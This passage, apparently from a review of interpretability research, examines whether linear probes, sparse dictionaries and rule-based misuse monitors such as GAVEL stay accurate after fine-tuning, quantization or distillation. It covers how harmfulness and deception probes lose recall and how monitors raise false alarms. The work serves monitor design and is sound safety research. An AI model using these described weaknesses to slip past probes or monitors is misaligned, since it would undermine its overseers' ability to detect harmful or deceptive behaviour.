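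The 720 cases in each LoRA row come from only six fine-tuned models, so the percentages are less certain than the number of cases suggests. The comparison with QLoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA rows average over training on general instructions, safety and privacy, while the QLoRA row covers only safety training. QLoRA's higher rate may therefore reflect the training data as well as the quantized base model.

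The change in a probe's performance depended as much on the concept as on the update. One of the four sets of prompts was XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe prompts. The figures below cover all updates, including quantization. The last column shows the change in the share of positive examples that the probe catches when it is allowed to flag only 1% of negative examples.

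| Concept | AUC before | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe request (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

A small drop in AUC can come with a larger practical loss. The median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 of AUC but 10 points of recall at the strict setting, the kind that would be needed to monitor ordinary traffic.

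Duan suggests that personal information is fragile because it depends on fine details of the text, which may occupy low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Some of the fine-tuning also taught models to rewrite text without personal information. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage the corresponding probe. The XSTest probes were fairly stable under safety training.

It may be possible to predict which probes need checking first. Duan trained a model to rank probes by expected loss, using only information available before testing the updated model. For a family of updates absent from its training data, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the true losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new language model, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.67 against 0.64).

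### Repairing a probe without labels

In a check of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In most of these cases the information had moved rather than disappeared, so Duan tried to move it back.

The method is to run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models. If x is the old activation for a prompt and x′ the new one, the aim is to find a map A that makes Ax′ close to x. The frozen probe then scores the new model with

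w·(Ax′) + b.

In the two-coordinate example, A would rotate every activation back by 90 degrees.

Of the 216 cases Duan tested, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet the second condition before any repair. The actual scores are more convincing. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan paired each new activation with the old activation for a different prompt, realignment made the scores much worse, as expected.

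The method is cheap, but it requires access to the old model and prompts that resemble what the new one will receive.

### Large rotations with little loss

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes still worked, without any adjustment, after much heavier training of the model. It trained probes on four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and applied them to two models derived from each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model.

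In the successor models, the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe XSTest prompts pointed 17 to 35 degrees away from its original direction. Yet the frozen probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of XSTest prompt, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source, OR-Bench.

A simple calculation shows why a rotation of this size need not do much damage. Imagine the activations for safe and unsafe prompts as two round clouds of equal spread σ, with centres a distance dσ apart. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other separates them by d standard deviations. For a probe at an angle θ to that line, the distance between the centres shrinks to dσ·cos θ, while the spread is still σ. The probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is

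AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A new probe trained on the reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of d = 2.09. The direction had rotated by 35.1 degrees, and cos 35.1° is 0.818, so a frozen probe should keep a separation of 1.71 and have an AUC of 0.886. Its actual AUC was 0.897. A rotation of 60 degrees would have halved the separation and lowered the AUC to about 0.77.

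| Base of the reasoning model | Angle | Predicted share kept | Measured share kept | AUC on base | Frozen probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

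The changes were also small because safe and unsafe prompts were easier to separate in the successors, which offset part of the loss from rotation (last three columns). The frozen probes were 0.006 to 0.033 worse than new probes across all eight successors.

The frozen probes kept more separation than the angle predicts in all four reasoning models. Real clouds are not round, and part of the rotation may have been at right angles to w, where it doesn't affect the probe. The evidence for this is weak, because each measured share is uncertain by at least ±0.11. For the instruction-tuned models, the measured share was above the prediction in two cases and below it in two.

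In the reasoning models, the harmfulness direction rotated about as far as 38 other directions that the study built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The size of the rotation therefore doesn't seem to be specific to harmfulness.

The probes' thresholds held up less well than their rankings. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. A developer who checked only AUC would have missed the extra false alarms.

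### Why do the results differ?

The two studies disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest. Quantization caused only 16 of Duan's 768 large drops. Among fine-tuned models alone, the rate of large drops must therefore be between 8% and 12% for XSTest and between 82% and 86% for personal information.

Part of that gap comes from measuring the loss in AUC. By the cosine calculation, a probe that starts with an AUC of 0.848 loses 0.05 after a rotation of about 36 degrees, whereas one that starts at 0.993 needs about 50 degrees to lose the same amount. The same rotation can therefore cause a large drop in AUC for personal information and almost none for XSTest. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because when the losses are converted into separation, the median is still larger for personal information (roughly a third) than for XSTest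 (8%).

Bakker and Louizos found that XSTest probes can get worse when the model is fine-tuned. They probed the same six layers as Duan, also at the last token of the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to answer unsafe requests with one of five short refusals. Averaged over the six layers, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points of AUC in the smaller model and 4.8 to 8.1 in the larger one, where a point is 0.01. A few hundred examples did more damage than DeepSeek's 800,000, so the amount of training can't be what matters most.

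Choosing a good layer doesn't seem to explain the transfer either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used the layer that worked best on its training prompts, but it also tested a simpler detector at every layer, and the worst loss was only 0.030.

Token position is a more plausible cause. That study averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt, without the formatting used for chat models. At the last token of a formatted prompt, the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. Training it to begin with "I'm sorry" could change that activation a great deal, and averaging over eight tokens would dilute the change. But position can't explain all of the damage, because Duan found that probes on the model's response lost more than probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030, in 12 cases). An experiment that varied only the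 token position, with the same models and updates, would show how much position matters.

### Describing activations by their distances to examples

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the problem of coordinates altogether. They chose a few hundred example prompts as anchors and described each activation by its angle to every anchor's activation:

s(x, a) = arccos[x·a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖)].

With 300 anchors, this gives 300 numbers, whatever the width of the model. If an update rotates every activation in the same way, including those of the anchors, the angles don't change. In the main version of the method, the vectors x and a combine the activations from all of a model's layers, so layers don't have to be matched between models.

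This made it possible to move probes between separately trained models. Success was measured by the share of a probe's AUC above chance that remained after the move. For probes that predicted, partway through a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, the average AUC was 81.8 points on the original model and 78.0 on other models. Chance is 50, so the share was (78.0 − 50)/(81.8 − 50), or 88%. The averages for other tasks were between 85% and 99%. In one test, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.8 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model.

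Some transfers failed completely. The mathematics probes scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 78.5. The information was present but arranged differently relative to the anchors. A developer with no labels for the new model would have had no warning that the probes would fail.

The anchored probes also held up better in the XSTest experiment. These are the losses in AUC after fine-tuning, in points:

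| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer at a time | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Anchored, one layer at a time | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Anchored, six layers combined | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The reason for the improvement is less clear. In the larger model, anchored probes on single layers did worse than ordinary ones, so combining layers may have helped more than the anchors did. The XSTest results don't include an ordinary probe on all six layers, which would be the right comparison. Resistance to rotation probably doesn't explain the improvement either, because these probes measured the updated model's activations against the original model's anchors, and recomputing the anchors with the updated model did not reliably help.

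### Has the probe failed, or has the model changed?

When a frozen probe does worse on an updated model, the model may have lost some of the information. Training a new probe on the updated model helps to show whether it has. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code. Each prompt listed several pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. The probe had to recover the matching task.

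The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, far less than the 98% in Duan's check. The model also got worse at a version of the task with ten pairs, from 59% correct to 51%, so the refitted probes' lower accuracy may reflect a real decline in the model. But refitted probes showed no clear trend in another measurement, and all of these results come from a single training run.

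Reinforcement learning doesn't always move activations this much. In a preliminary run for the study of reasoning models, checkpoints from another project had activations almost identical to those of their base models (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), and the AUC of frozen probes changed by no more than 0.002.

Nonlinear probes can also be reused as a model trains. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict from a checkpoint's activations whether that checkpoint would solve a problem. They report that probes trained on earlier checkpoints could also make predictions for later ones.

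Fine-tuning can also change the beliefs that a probe measures. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned models on invented documents to give them false beliefs. This also made the models more willing to treat unrelated invented companies and characters as real. Truth probes fitted on the original Qwen3-14B fell from an AUC of 0.84 to 0.65 at telling real things from fictional ones. Learning the weight change on the base model and then adding it to the chat model did less damage to the model's other beliefs, and AUC fell only to 0.75. The test's labels recorded what is real in the world, so if the model now represents an invented company as real, a probe that marks it as real is scored as wrong even though it reads the model correctly.

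In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes' AUC fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82 at most, although the model's own answers had also become much more credulous. AUC depends only on ranking, so it can stay high as long as real things still tend to score above fictional ones, even by a smaller margin.

Realignment is risky for deception probes because they are supposed to detect the state of the model. Duan's probes all classified prompts, whose labels stay the same when the model changes. If the old model answered a prompt honestly and the new one lies, realigning on that prompt would push the new activation towards the old, honest one, and might hide the change the probe is meant to detect. It would be safer to align on prompts where nobody expects the two models to behave differently, then test the probe on known examples of deception by the new model.

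### Moving a feature dictionary to a changed model

When a model changes, a dictionary's thousands of directions can go out of date, and so can the labels on its features. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes two earlier studies. Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied dictionaries trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. For Mistral-7B, the old dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. For an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the old dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse in several families of models. The features were still relevant but fired in different patterns, so a label written for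 the base model might be wrong for the chat model even where the reconstruction is good.

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) followed dictionaries through repeated model updates. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time only on text generated by the previous generation. For comparison, they trained a second line of models on the same amount of real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of the comparison model for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

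The frozen dictionaries fitted the models trained on synthetic text progressively worse than they fitted the comparison models. In Pythia, this happened with every size and type of dictionary, and the fit worsened most for the largest one. In Gemma, a dictionary for layer 5 fitted nearly as well as before, while one for layer 19 fitted much worse. Layers further from the input tend to represent more abstract properties, which may be more sensitive to a change in training data, but Gupte and colleagues did not test this explanation.

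They use a simplified dictionary to show what makes an old one fail. Suppose it may keep only one direction, and that the activations have a variance of 4 along their main direction and 1 at right angles to it. The best dictionary keeps the main direction and captures a variance of 4. If an update rotates the main direction by 30 degrees, the old dictionary captures 4cos²30° + 1sin²30°, or 3.25. The cost of not updating it is the difference:

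cost = (4 − 1)·sin²30° = 0.75.

If an update only increases the variance without changing the main direction, the old dictionary is still the best one.

Gupte and colleagues then trained the old dictionaries further on each new model. This almost completely restored the reconstruction, but not always the usefulness of single features, which they tested with 35 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text. In Pythia, a classifier that could use all the features did about as well as in the comparison model. One that could use only the best one, two or five features still did worse after the extra training, because the information was spread across more features. In Gemma, there was no consistent loss of this kind.

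Reconstruction can't detect this problem. As in the earlier example of two neurons, turning both axes by 45 degrees loses no information, but it splits one feature's signal between two, so the old label fits neither. Anyone who retrains a dictionary therefore has to check its labels again. The size of the effect in ordinary updates could be quite different, because training entirely on synthetic text is an extreme case and each line of models came from a single training run.

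### Do rules survive better?

A rule such as "fires on colour words" describes text rather than directions inside the model, so it stays readable even if those directions rotate. It is also easy to retest, because a program that can apply the rule can label any amount of new text, run it through the updated model and compute precision and recall, as for the colour-word unit at the start. Retesting a probe for harmfulness requires new labels from people or another model.

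The unit that an explanation describes can change. Only 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium had close counterparts in copies trained from different random weights, so a rule about a numbered neuron will rarely apply to another model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights, so a unit is more likely to keep its role. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced how a model tracks which object has which property, and found that the same components did this after fine-tuning, but more strongly. However, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that how a model computes a refusal depends on how developers trained it after pretraining, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

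Rules about a procedure are less tied to particular units. The test for an induction head works on any transformer, although the list of heads that pass it must be remade for each model. All ten of the small transformers that learned to find the most frequent character in a string decompiled to the same three-line program, despite having different weights. For a large model, it would be useful to know whether the procedure has changed before describing it again.

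Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test this without writing the procedure down. They start with two models and the circuit that each uses for a task. By altering parts outside a model's circuit, they make a variant that should still follow the same procedure. They then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Similarity means how well a linear transformation converts one set of activations into the other, so a rotation doesn't count as a difference. Each round compares both models in this way and scores 1 for each that is closer to its own variant. The final measure is

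congruity = 1 − |average score per round − 1|.

If both models follow the same procedure, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, and the average and the congruity are then both 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the average is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs in RASP that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between models with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected how different the procedures were.

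Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying indirect objects. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same circuit and that the two families use different ones. Congruity scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If a Pythia model with 160 million parameters follows the same procedure as one with 2.8 billion, researchers could study the small one and apply their explanation to the large one. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

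These experiments compare separate models, but the method could also compare one model before and after an update. Low congruity would be a reason to work out the circuit again. High congruity would suggest that the procedure had survived, but individual units might still have changed roles, because an update could move a step from one head to another. A more direct test of rules about single units would be to keep the rules fixed and compute their precision and recall at every checkpoint. Computing the AUC of frozen probes for the same concepts would show how rules and probes compare under the same updates.

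### Keeping the code working

Probes and rules also depend on the software that records activations. For Qwen2 and Llama models, the Hugging Face library returns the residual stream after each layer, but it normalizes the last one first. A probe for the last layer therefore gets numbers on a different scale from a probe for the layer before. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that this affected one of its results. Its code also did not fix the library version, so someone who repeats the work later may be running different software. The paper's probes rescale each coordinate using its average and spread in the base model, so anyone who reuses them needs those numbers as well as the weights.

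New architectures require further work because developers name and arrange the parts of their models differently. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, was built around its own versions of supported models. This gives every model the same named parts, but someone has to write and check a conversion for each new architecture. A newer library, nnterp, avoids this rewriting by keeping the original Hugging Face code and giving its parts standard names, though the names still have to point to the right places when the underlying code changes. When a probe fails after an update, running a few fixed prompts through the unchanged model with the old and new software can show whether the software changed the activations.

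## Can written rules be combined with learned detectors?

Fine-tuning a model can make a probe less accurate even when people still want to detect the same thing. Some recent methods separate the learned detectors from the definition of what to detect. The detectors turn activations into a few named true-or-false variables, and an explicit rule combines these variables into a decision. People can read and edit the rule, but the detectors are as opaque as any other probe.

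A system that combines written rules with learned detectors can go wrong in two ways. In a variable error, a detector's output doesn't match its name, for example when "asks for personal information" is true for a conversation in which nobody asks for any. Better training data may fix this. In a rule error, every variable is correct but the rule still gives the wrong answer, so the rule needs to be changed.

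### A monitor built from cognitive elements

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, used this design to detect misuse of language models. Their variables are 23 "cognitive elements", which are tasks, behaviours or topics such as building trust, making threats or taxation. They build and use the detectors as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes 300 short texts for each element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats.
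2. They ask the monitored model to think about the element while revising each text, and record the attention outputs from its middle and later layers as it writes. Having the model simply read the texts gave less accurate detectors.
3. They train a small recurrent network on these activations to estimate the probability that each element is present. Each training text illustrates only one element, but the network can detect several at once.
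4. An element becomes true when its probability passes a threshold anywhere in the conversation. Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT.

The rule for phishing, in which someone uses the model to write messages that trick people into revealing information, is

creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information).

If the model writes an email telling customers to follow a link and confirm their accounts, the variables "creating content" and "click" are both true and the rule fires. A recipe makes only "creating content" true, and advice about which button to press in settings makes only "click" true. But because variables stay true for the whole conversation, the rule would also fire if the model wrote a birthday poem and later gave advice about settings. The error would be in the rule, since every variable would be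 correct.

Even the readable version needs checking against the formula. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' example, it lists "grant" as one of the solicitations, but the formula uses the element for providing information and leaves out the separate element for granting access. An auditor who read only the readable version would be wrong about what the monitor detects.

The form of a rule also determines how errors in its detectors combine. Suppose each of the four detectors independently misses 10% of real cases and fires wrongly on 5% of other conversations. The rule then catches a phishing email with one kind of solicitation 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95²), or 82%, of the time. In a harmless conversation with none of the four elements, the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95³), or 0.7%. If the model is writing something harmless, the rate rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.95³), or 13%, because the writing detector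 usually fires and the AND then blocks few false alarms.

### Fewer false alarms, but not everywhere

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, each with 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier directly on activations from misuse conversations and adapted CAST, a steering method that compares activations with a single direction, much as a linear probe does.

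| Method | Mean AUC | False alarms, related subjects | False alarms, phishing only | False alarms, UltraChat | False alarms, DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Misuse classifier | 0.97 | 7% | 35% | 3% | 0% |
| CAST | 0.68 | 60% | 80% | 2% | 61% |

GAVEL was much better than the misuse classifier at telling misuse from harmless conversations on the same subject, and it still detected 95% of the phishing conversations. A different threshold would not have let the classifier match GAVEL on phishing, because the classifier also ranked conversations less well, with an AUC of 0.89 against GAVEL's 0.99.

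On UltraChat, however, GAVEL wrongly flagged 88 of every 1,000 harmless chats, almost three times as many as the misuse classifier. This may be because people often ask chatbots to write things, which satisfies the "creating content" condition in four of the nine rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not report which rules fired.

The main test also favours GAVEL somewhat, because the same researchers chose the scenarios and wrote the rules, and GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the test conversations. In a separate test on existing safety datasets, an automated tool wrote new elements and rules. The resulting monitors detected 91% to 98% of cases in three categories but only 76% of phishing cases. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for this test.

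### What can change without retraining?

Once the detectors are trained, anyone who runs the monitor can remove a condition, add an existing element, change a threshold or change the response to an alarm without further training. For instance, a company whose assistant writes sign-up emails could delete "click" from the phishing rule, though the monitor would then miss phishing that relies only on a link. Adding a condition with no matching element, such as impersonating a bank, would require new example texts and further training of the detector network.

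An edited rule takes effect immediately, but its error rate is unknown until someone tests it. Rozenfeld and colleagues set the thresholds for their original rules partly with held-out misuse conversations, so those thresholds may not suit a new rule.

Operators who move the monitor to another model can keep the rules and example texts, but they have to record new activations, retrain the detector network and check the thresholds. Rozenfeld and colleagues did this for Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. An updated version of the same model may also need this work, since detectors can become less accurate after fine-tuning. The monitor may work in a new language without this work. With only English examples, it detected 95% of phishing conversations in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin, so its variables can't simply be lists of English words.

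### Learning the rule as well

People wrote GAVEL's rules to describe what they wanted to detect. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a rule that imitates a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Most of its experiments use a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned separately for each task. Six of the tasks have two possible answers, such as spam or not spam.

To get named variables without training detectors, they use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It estimates which words an intermediate activation tends to make the model more likely to output, there or later in the text. For layer ℓ, it first computes

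J = average of Σ ∂h_final(p′) / ∂h(p),

where h(p) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position p, h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, and the sum covers position p and all later positions. Each term shows how a small change at p would affect the last layer. Gao and colleagues averaged J over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. The word scores for a particular activation are then

scores = U · Norm(J h),

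where Norm is the model's final normalization step and U is the matrix that converts the last layer into token scores.

The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. At each position in the input and each layer from about the middle of the model onwards, they keep the three highest-scoring words. The variable "worse" is true for an input if "worse" makes the top three anywhere. They exclude words that name the task or its labels, such as "sentiment" and "positive".
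2. They rank the variables by how differently they behave on inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. If "bad" is true for 60% of reviews classified as negative and 10% of those classified as positive, the gap is 0.5. The best rule using this variable alone then has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%.
3. They fit either a formula of up to five variables, joined by AND and OR, or a scorecard. The scorecard adds a learned weight for each true variable to a constant, and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it isn't.

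The table shows how often the rules gave the same answer as the classifier on new inputs, averaged over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer would score 53.7%. The last column comes from scorecards whose variables record only whether a word appears in the text.

| Rule | Internal variables | Literal words |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with 1 variable | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Scorecard with 2 variables | 81.1% | 64.6% |
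| Formula with up to 5 variables | 86.0% | not tested |
| Scorecard with 16 variables | 88.8% | 71.7% |

For 16 variables, agreement ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Agreement was similarly high without the Jacobian. On four tasks, it was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with the simpler logit lens, which leaves out the Jacobian, and 91.7% with features from a sparse autoencoder. However, the Jacobian lens produced more readable names, giving complete English words for 63 of 64 selected variables, compared with 24 for the logit lens.

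High agreement doesn't show that a rule has captured how the classifier reaches its answers. The classifiers were right 92.0% of the time on average, so a rule that always gave the correct answer would agree with them that often without imitating them. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels, agreement with the classifiers was still 88.7%.

The classifiers' mistakes are more informative, because a rule that had learned only the task would not repeat them. The original scorecards matched the classifier's wrong answer on 66.2% of 281 mistakes, compared with 63.7% for the refitted scorecards and 50.9% for literal words. The internal variables therefore seem to carry some information about how the classifiers make mistakes, but learning the weights from the classifiers added little.

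### Why "worse" need not mean the word

In one example, the input "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" made the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing" true, although only "bad" appears in the text. An activation on "bad" could easily favour "worse", because the words occur in similar contexts. "Amazing" came from the activation at "soooo", which may represent emphasis rather than praise. The scorecard still counted it as evidence for a positive review, but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it.

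Such cases were typical, since on average a variable's word appeared in the input only 9.8% of the times the variable was true. Scorecards that ignored these literal matches agreed with the classifier 88.6% of the time, compared with 63.3% for those that used only literal matches. Some of the signal came from punctuation. For toxicity, ignoring positions without a letter or digit lowered agreement from 90.5% to 84.7%.

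The variable is therefore called "worse" only because the lens ranked that word highly, which doesn't establish what the activation represents. A false value means that the word never reached the top three, not that something is better. The variable still needs a tested label, as any other unit does.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the rules point to parts of the input that affect the classifier. For each input, they took the true variable that contributed most to the scorecard, deleted the words where the lens had found it, and predicted which way the classifier's score would move. As a control, they deleted the same number of random words. The prediction was right more often for targeted deletions than for random ones in all six tasks, by 12.5 percentage points on average.

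In one toxic comment, the lens found "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both words changed the classifier's answer to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. But deleting "dark" and "shameless" also turned off three other variables, so the test shows that the words matter without showing that the classifier uses a variable that means "hate". Changing the activation while leaving the text alone would be a more direct test.

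### The right decision from the wrong variables

Gao and colleagues also measured how much errors in the variables affect a rule's decisions. They kept each 16-variable scorecard fixed but trained a separate model, with 33 million parameters, to predict the variables from the text alone. The model got all 16 right on only 18.4% of inputs and averaged 3.7 errors per input, but the scorecard's decision stayed the same on 88.2% of inputs.

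An error changes the decision only if it moves the score across zero. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the text model missed "amazing" and wrongly added seven negative variables. The score moved from −2.3 to −8.8, so the decision stayed negative, but anyone who read the list of variables as an explanation would have been wrong about half of them.

The text model's errors increased agreement with the classifier from 88.8% to 91.1%, because they tended to move the score towards the classifier's answer. Gao and colleagues then trained a version that also learned to predict the classifier's answer. Agreement rose to 93.3%, but the variables became less accurate, with their average F1 falling from 0.69 to 0.66. Measuring agreement on the final decision won't show whether variables carry hints about the answer under misleading names.

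### Rules tied to neurons

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) start from individual neurons instead of borrowing names from the vocabulary. They study a six-layer DistilBERT model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each emotion, they choose the neurons that best separate it from the others and find a threshold for each neuron. Each neuron becomes a variable that is true when its activation is above the threshold. A decision tree then reduces the observed combinations of true and false values to AND and OR rules.

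Rules over the last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network, but the two could still make different mistakes. The network's computation is also almost complete by the last layer, and rules over the first layer were only 38.92% accurate. Even after simplification, the last-layer rules had 114 alternatives with about four to six conditions each.

To find the words that control the variables, Geng and colleagues then masked each word and checked whether an active rule stopped holding. For sadness, the top rule in the last layer depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", while rules in the first two layers depended mostly on words such as "the" and "I". Masking intervenes on the text, so it shows what makes the neurons fire but not whether the network depends on those neurons.

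Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, test that directly. Their method, MechaRule, fixes one neuron at its average value while the model writes its answer and records which answers change between right and wrong. It then learns a rule that predicts when answers will change. The rule's conditions are tests proposed partly by a language model, such as whether the first number in an arithmetic problem is divisible by 3. Sovrano and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of an MLP block's output, after the block has projected its wide hidden vector back to a smaller size.

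Testing every neuron would be slow, so MechaRule fixes whole groups of neurons and splits only the groups with a large effect. Where Sovrano and colleagues could compare this method with testing every candidate, it used 2.14% as many interventions. It found 97.0% of the neurons with the strongest effects but only 66.0% of all neurons whose effects were above the threshold.

They located 1,749 influential neurons across three models and two tasks, arithmetic and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). For only 399 of these (about 23%), the learned rule predicted the effect well on new examples, with a correlation of at least 0.70 between predicted and actual changes.

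The search starts from rules that separate the model's successes from its failures. When Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the labels before learning these starting rules, only 124 neurons ended up with good rules. Starting rules learned from the unshuffled labels helped mainly by leading the search to more neurons. Among neurons for which the method could produce any rule, the share with a good one was higher after shuffling (51% against 27%), perhaps because the search then found only neurons with obvious effects.

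Sovrano and colleagues also report that they could reverse 97.6% to 100% of correct arithmetic answers and successful jailbreaks. In nearly every such case, at least one located neuron changed the result on its own, but this doesn't mean that the rules explain nearly every case. A neuron can also be necessary without being specific to the starting rule. In Qwen2-7B, holding one early-layer neuron's activation fixed made the model fail at least 97% of the problems it normally got right, whether or not they matched that rule. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows that a neuron is necessary under this intervention, not that it is sufficient or that the rule is the only possible description.

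### An explanation or a readable last step?

GAVEL's phishing rule explains why the monitor raised an alarm, but not how Mistral-7B writes a phishing email, because people wrote the rule and the model need not follow it. The rule may be enough for an operator who wants to know which condition caused a false alarm. J-Miner makes the stronger claim that a rule approximates how a classifier decides, so the rule's variables need to correspond to something the classifier uses.

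A readable rule explains less when its detectors do more of the classification. The rule "refuse if phishing", built on a single "phishing" detector, would be easy to read but explain nothing, because the detector would do all the classification. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda, "creating content AND electoral politics", is close to this extreme. Taken literally, it would flag a neutral lesson plan about voting.

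Rozenfeld and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 suggests that errors in the detectors can cancel errors in the rules. GPT-4 judged the text of harmless conversations about elections and flagged 30% of them when given the definitions behind the rules, but none without the definitions. GAVEL flagged 1%. GPT-4 may have misapplied the definitions. If it didn't, GAVEL's detectors must respond to something narrower than their names suggest, and the monitor works because this offsets an error in the rules. More accurate detectors would then make the monitor worse.

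The variables in J-Miner seem to capture evidence that the network has not yet turned into a decision, rather than just restating the answer. On three tasks, rules that used only layer 14 agreed with the classifier 83% to 89% of the time. At that layer, the lens recovered the answer itself only 55% to 60% of the time from the position where the classifier gives it.

Reversing the design leaves the same problem. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a network on tabular data so that its prediction is a weighted sum of dictionary features, then wrote a rule for each feature. The prediction is exactly that sum, but the rules only approximate the features. One feature in census data has the rule "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week", which covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate the feature. Coverage ranges from 24% to 82% across the examples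 they list. Predictive Concept Decoders have a similar weakness, because an answer that passes through 16 concepts is only as clear as the concepts' labels.

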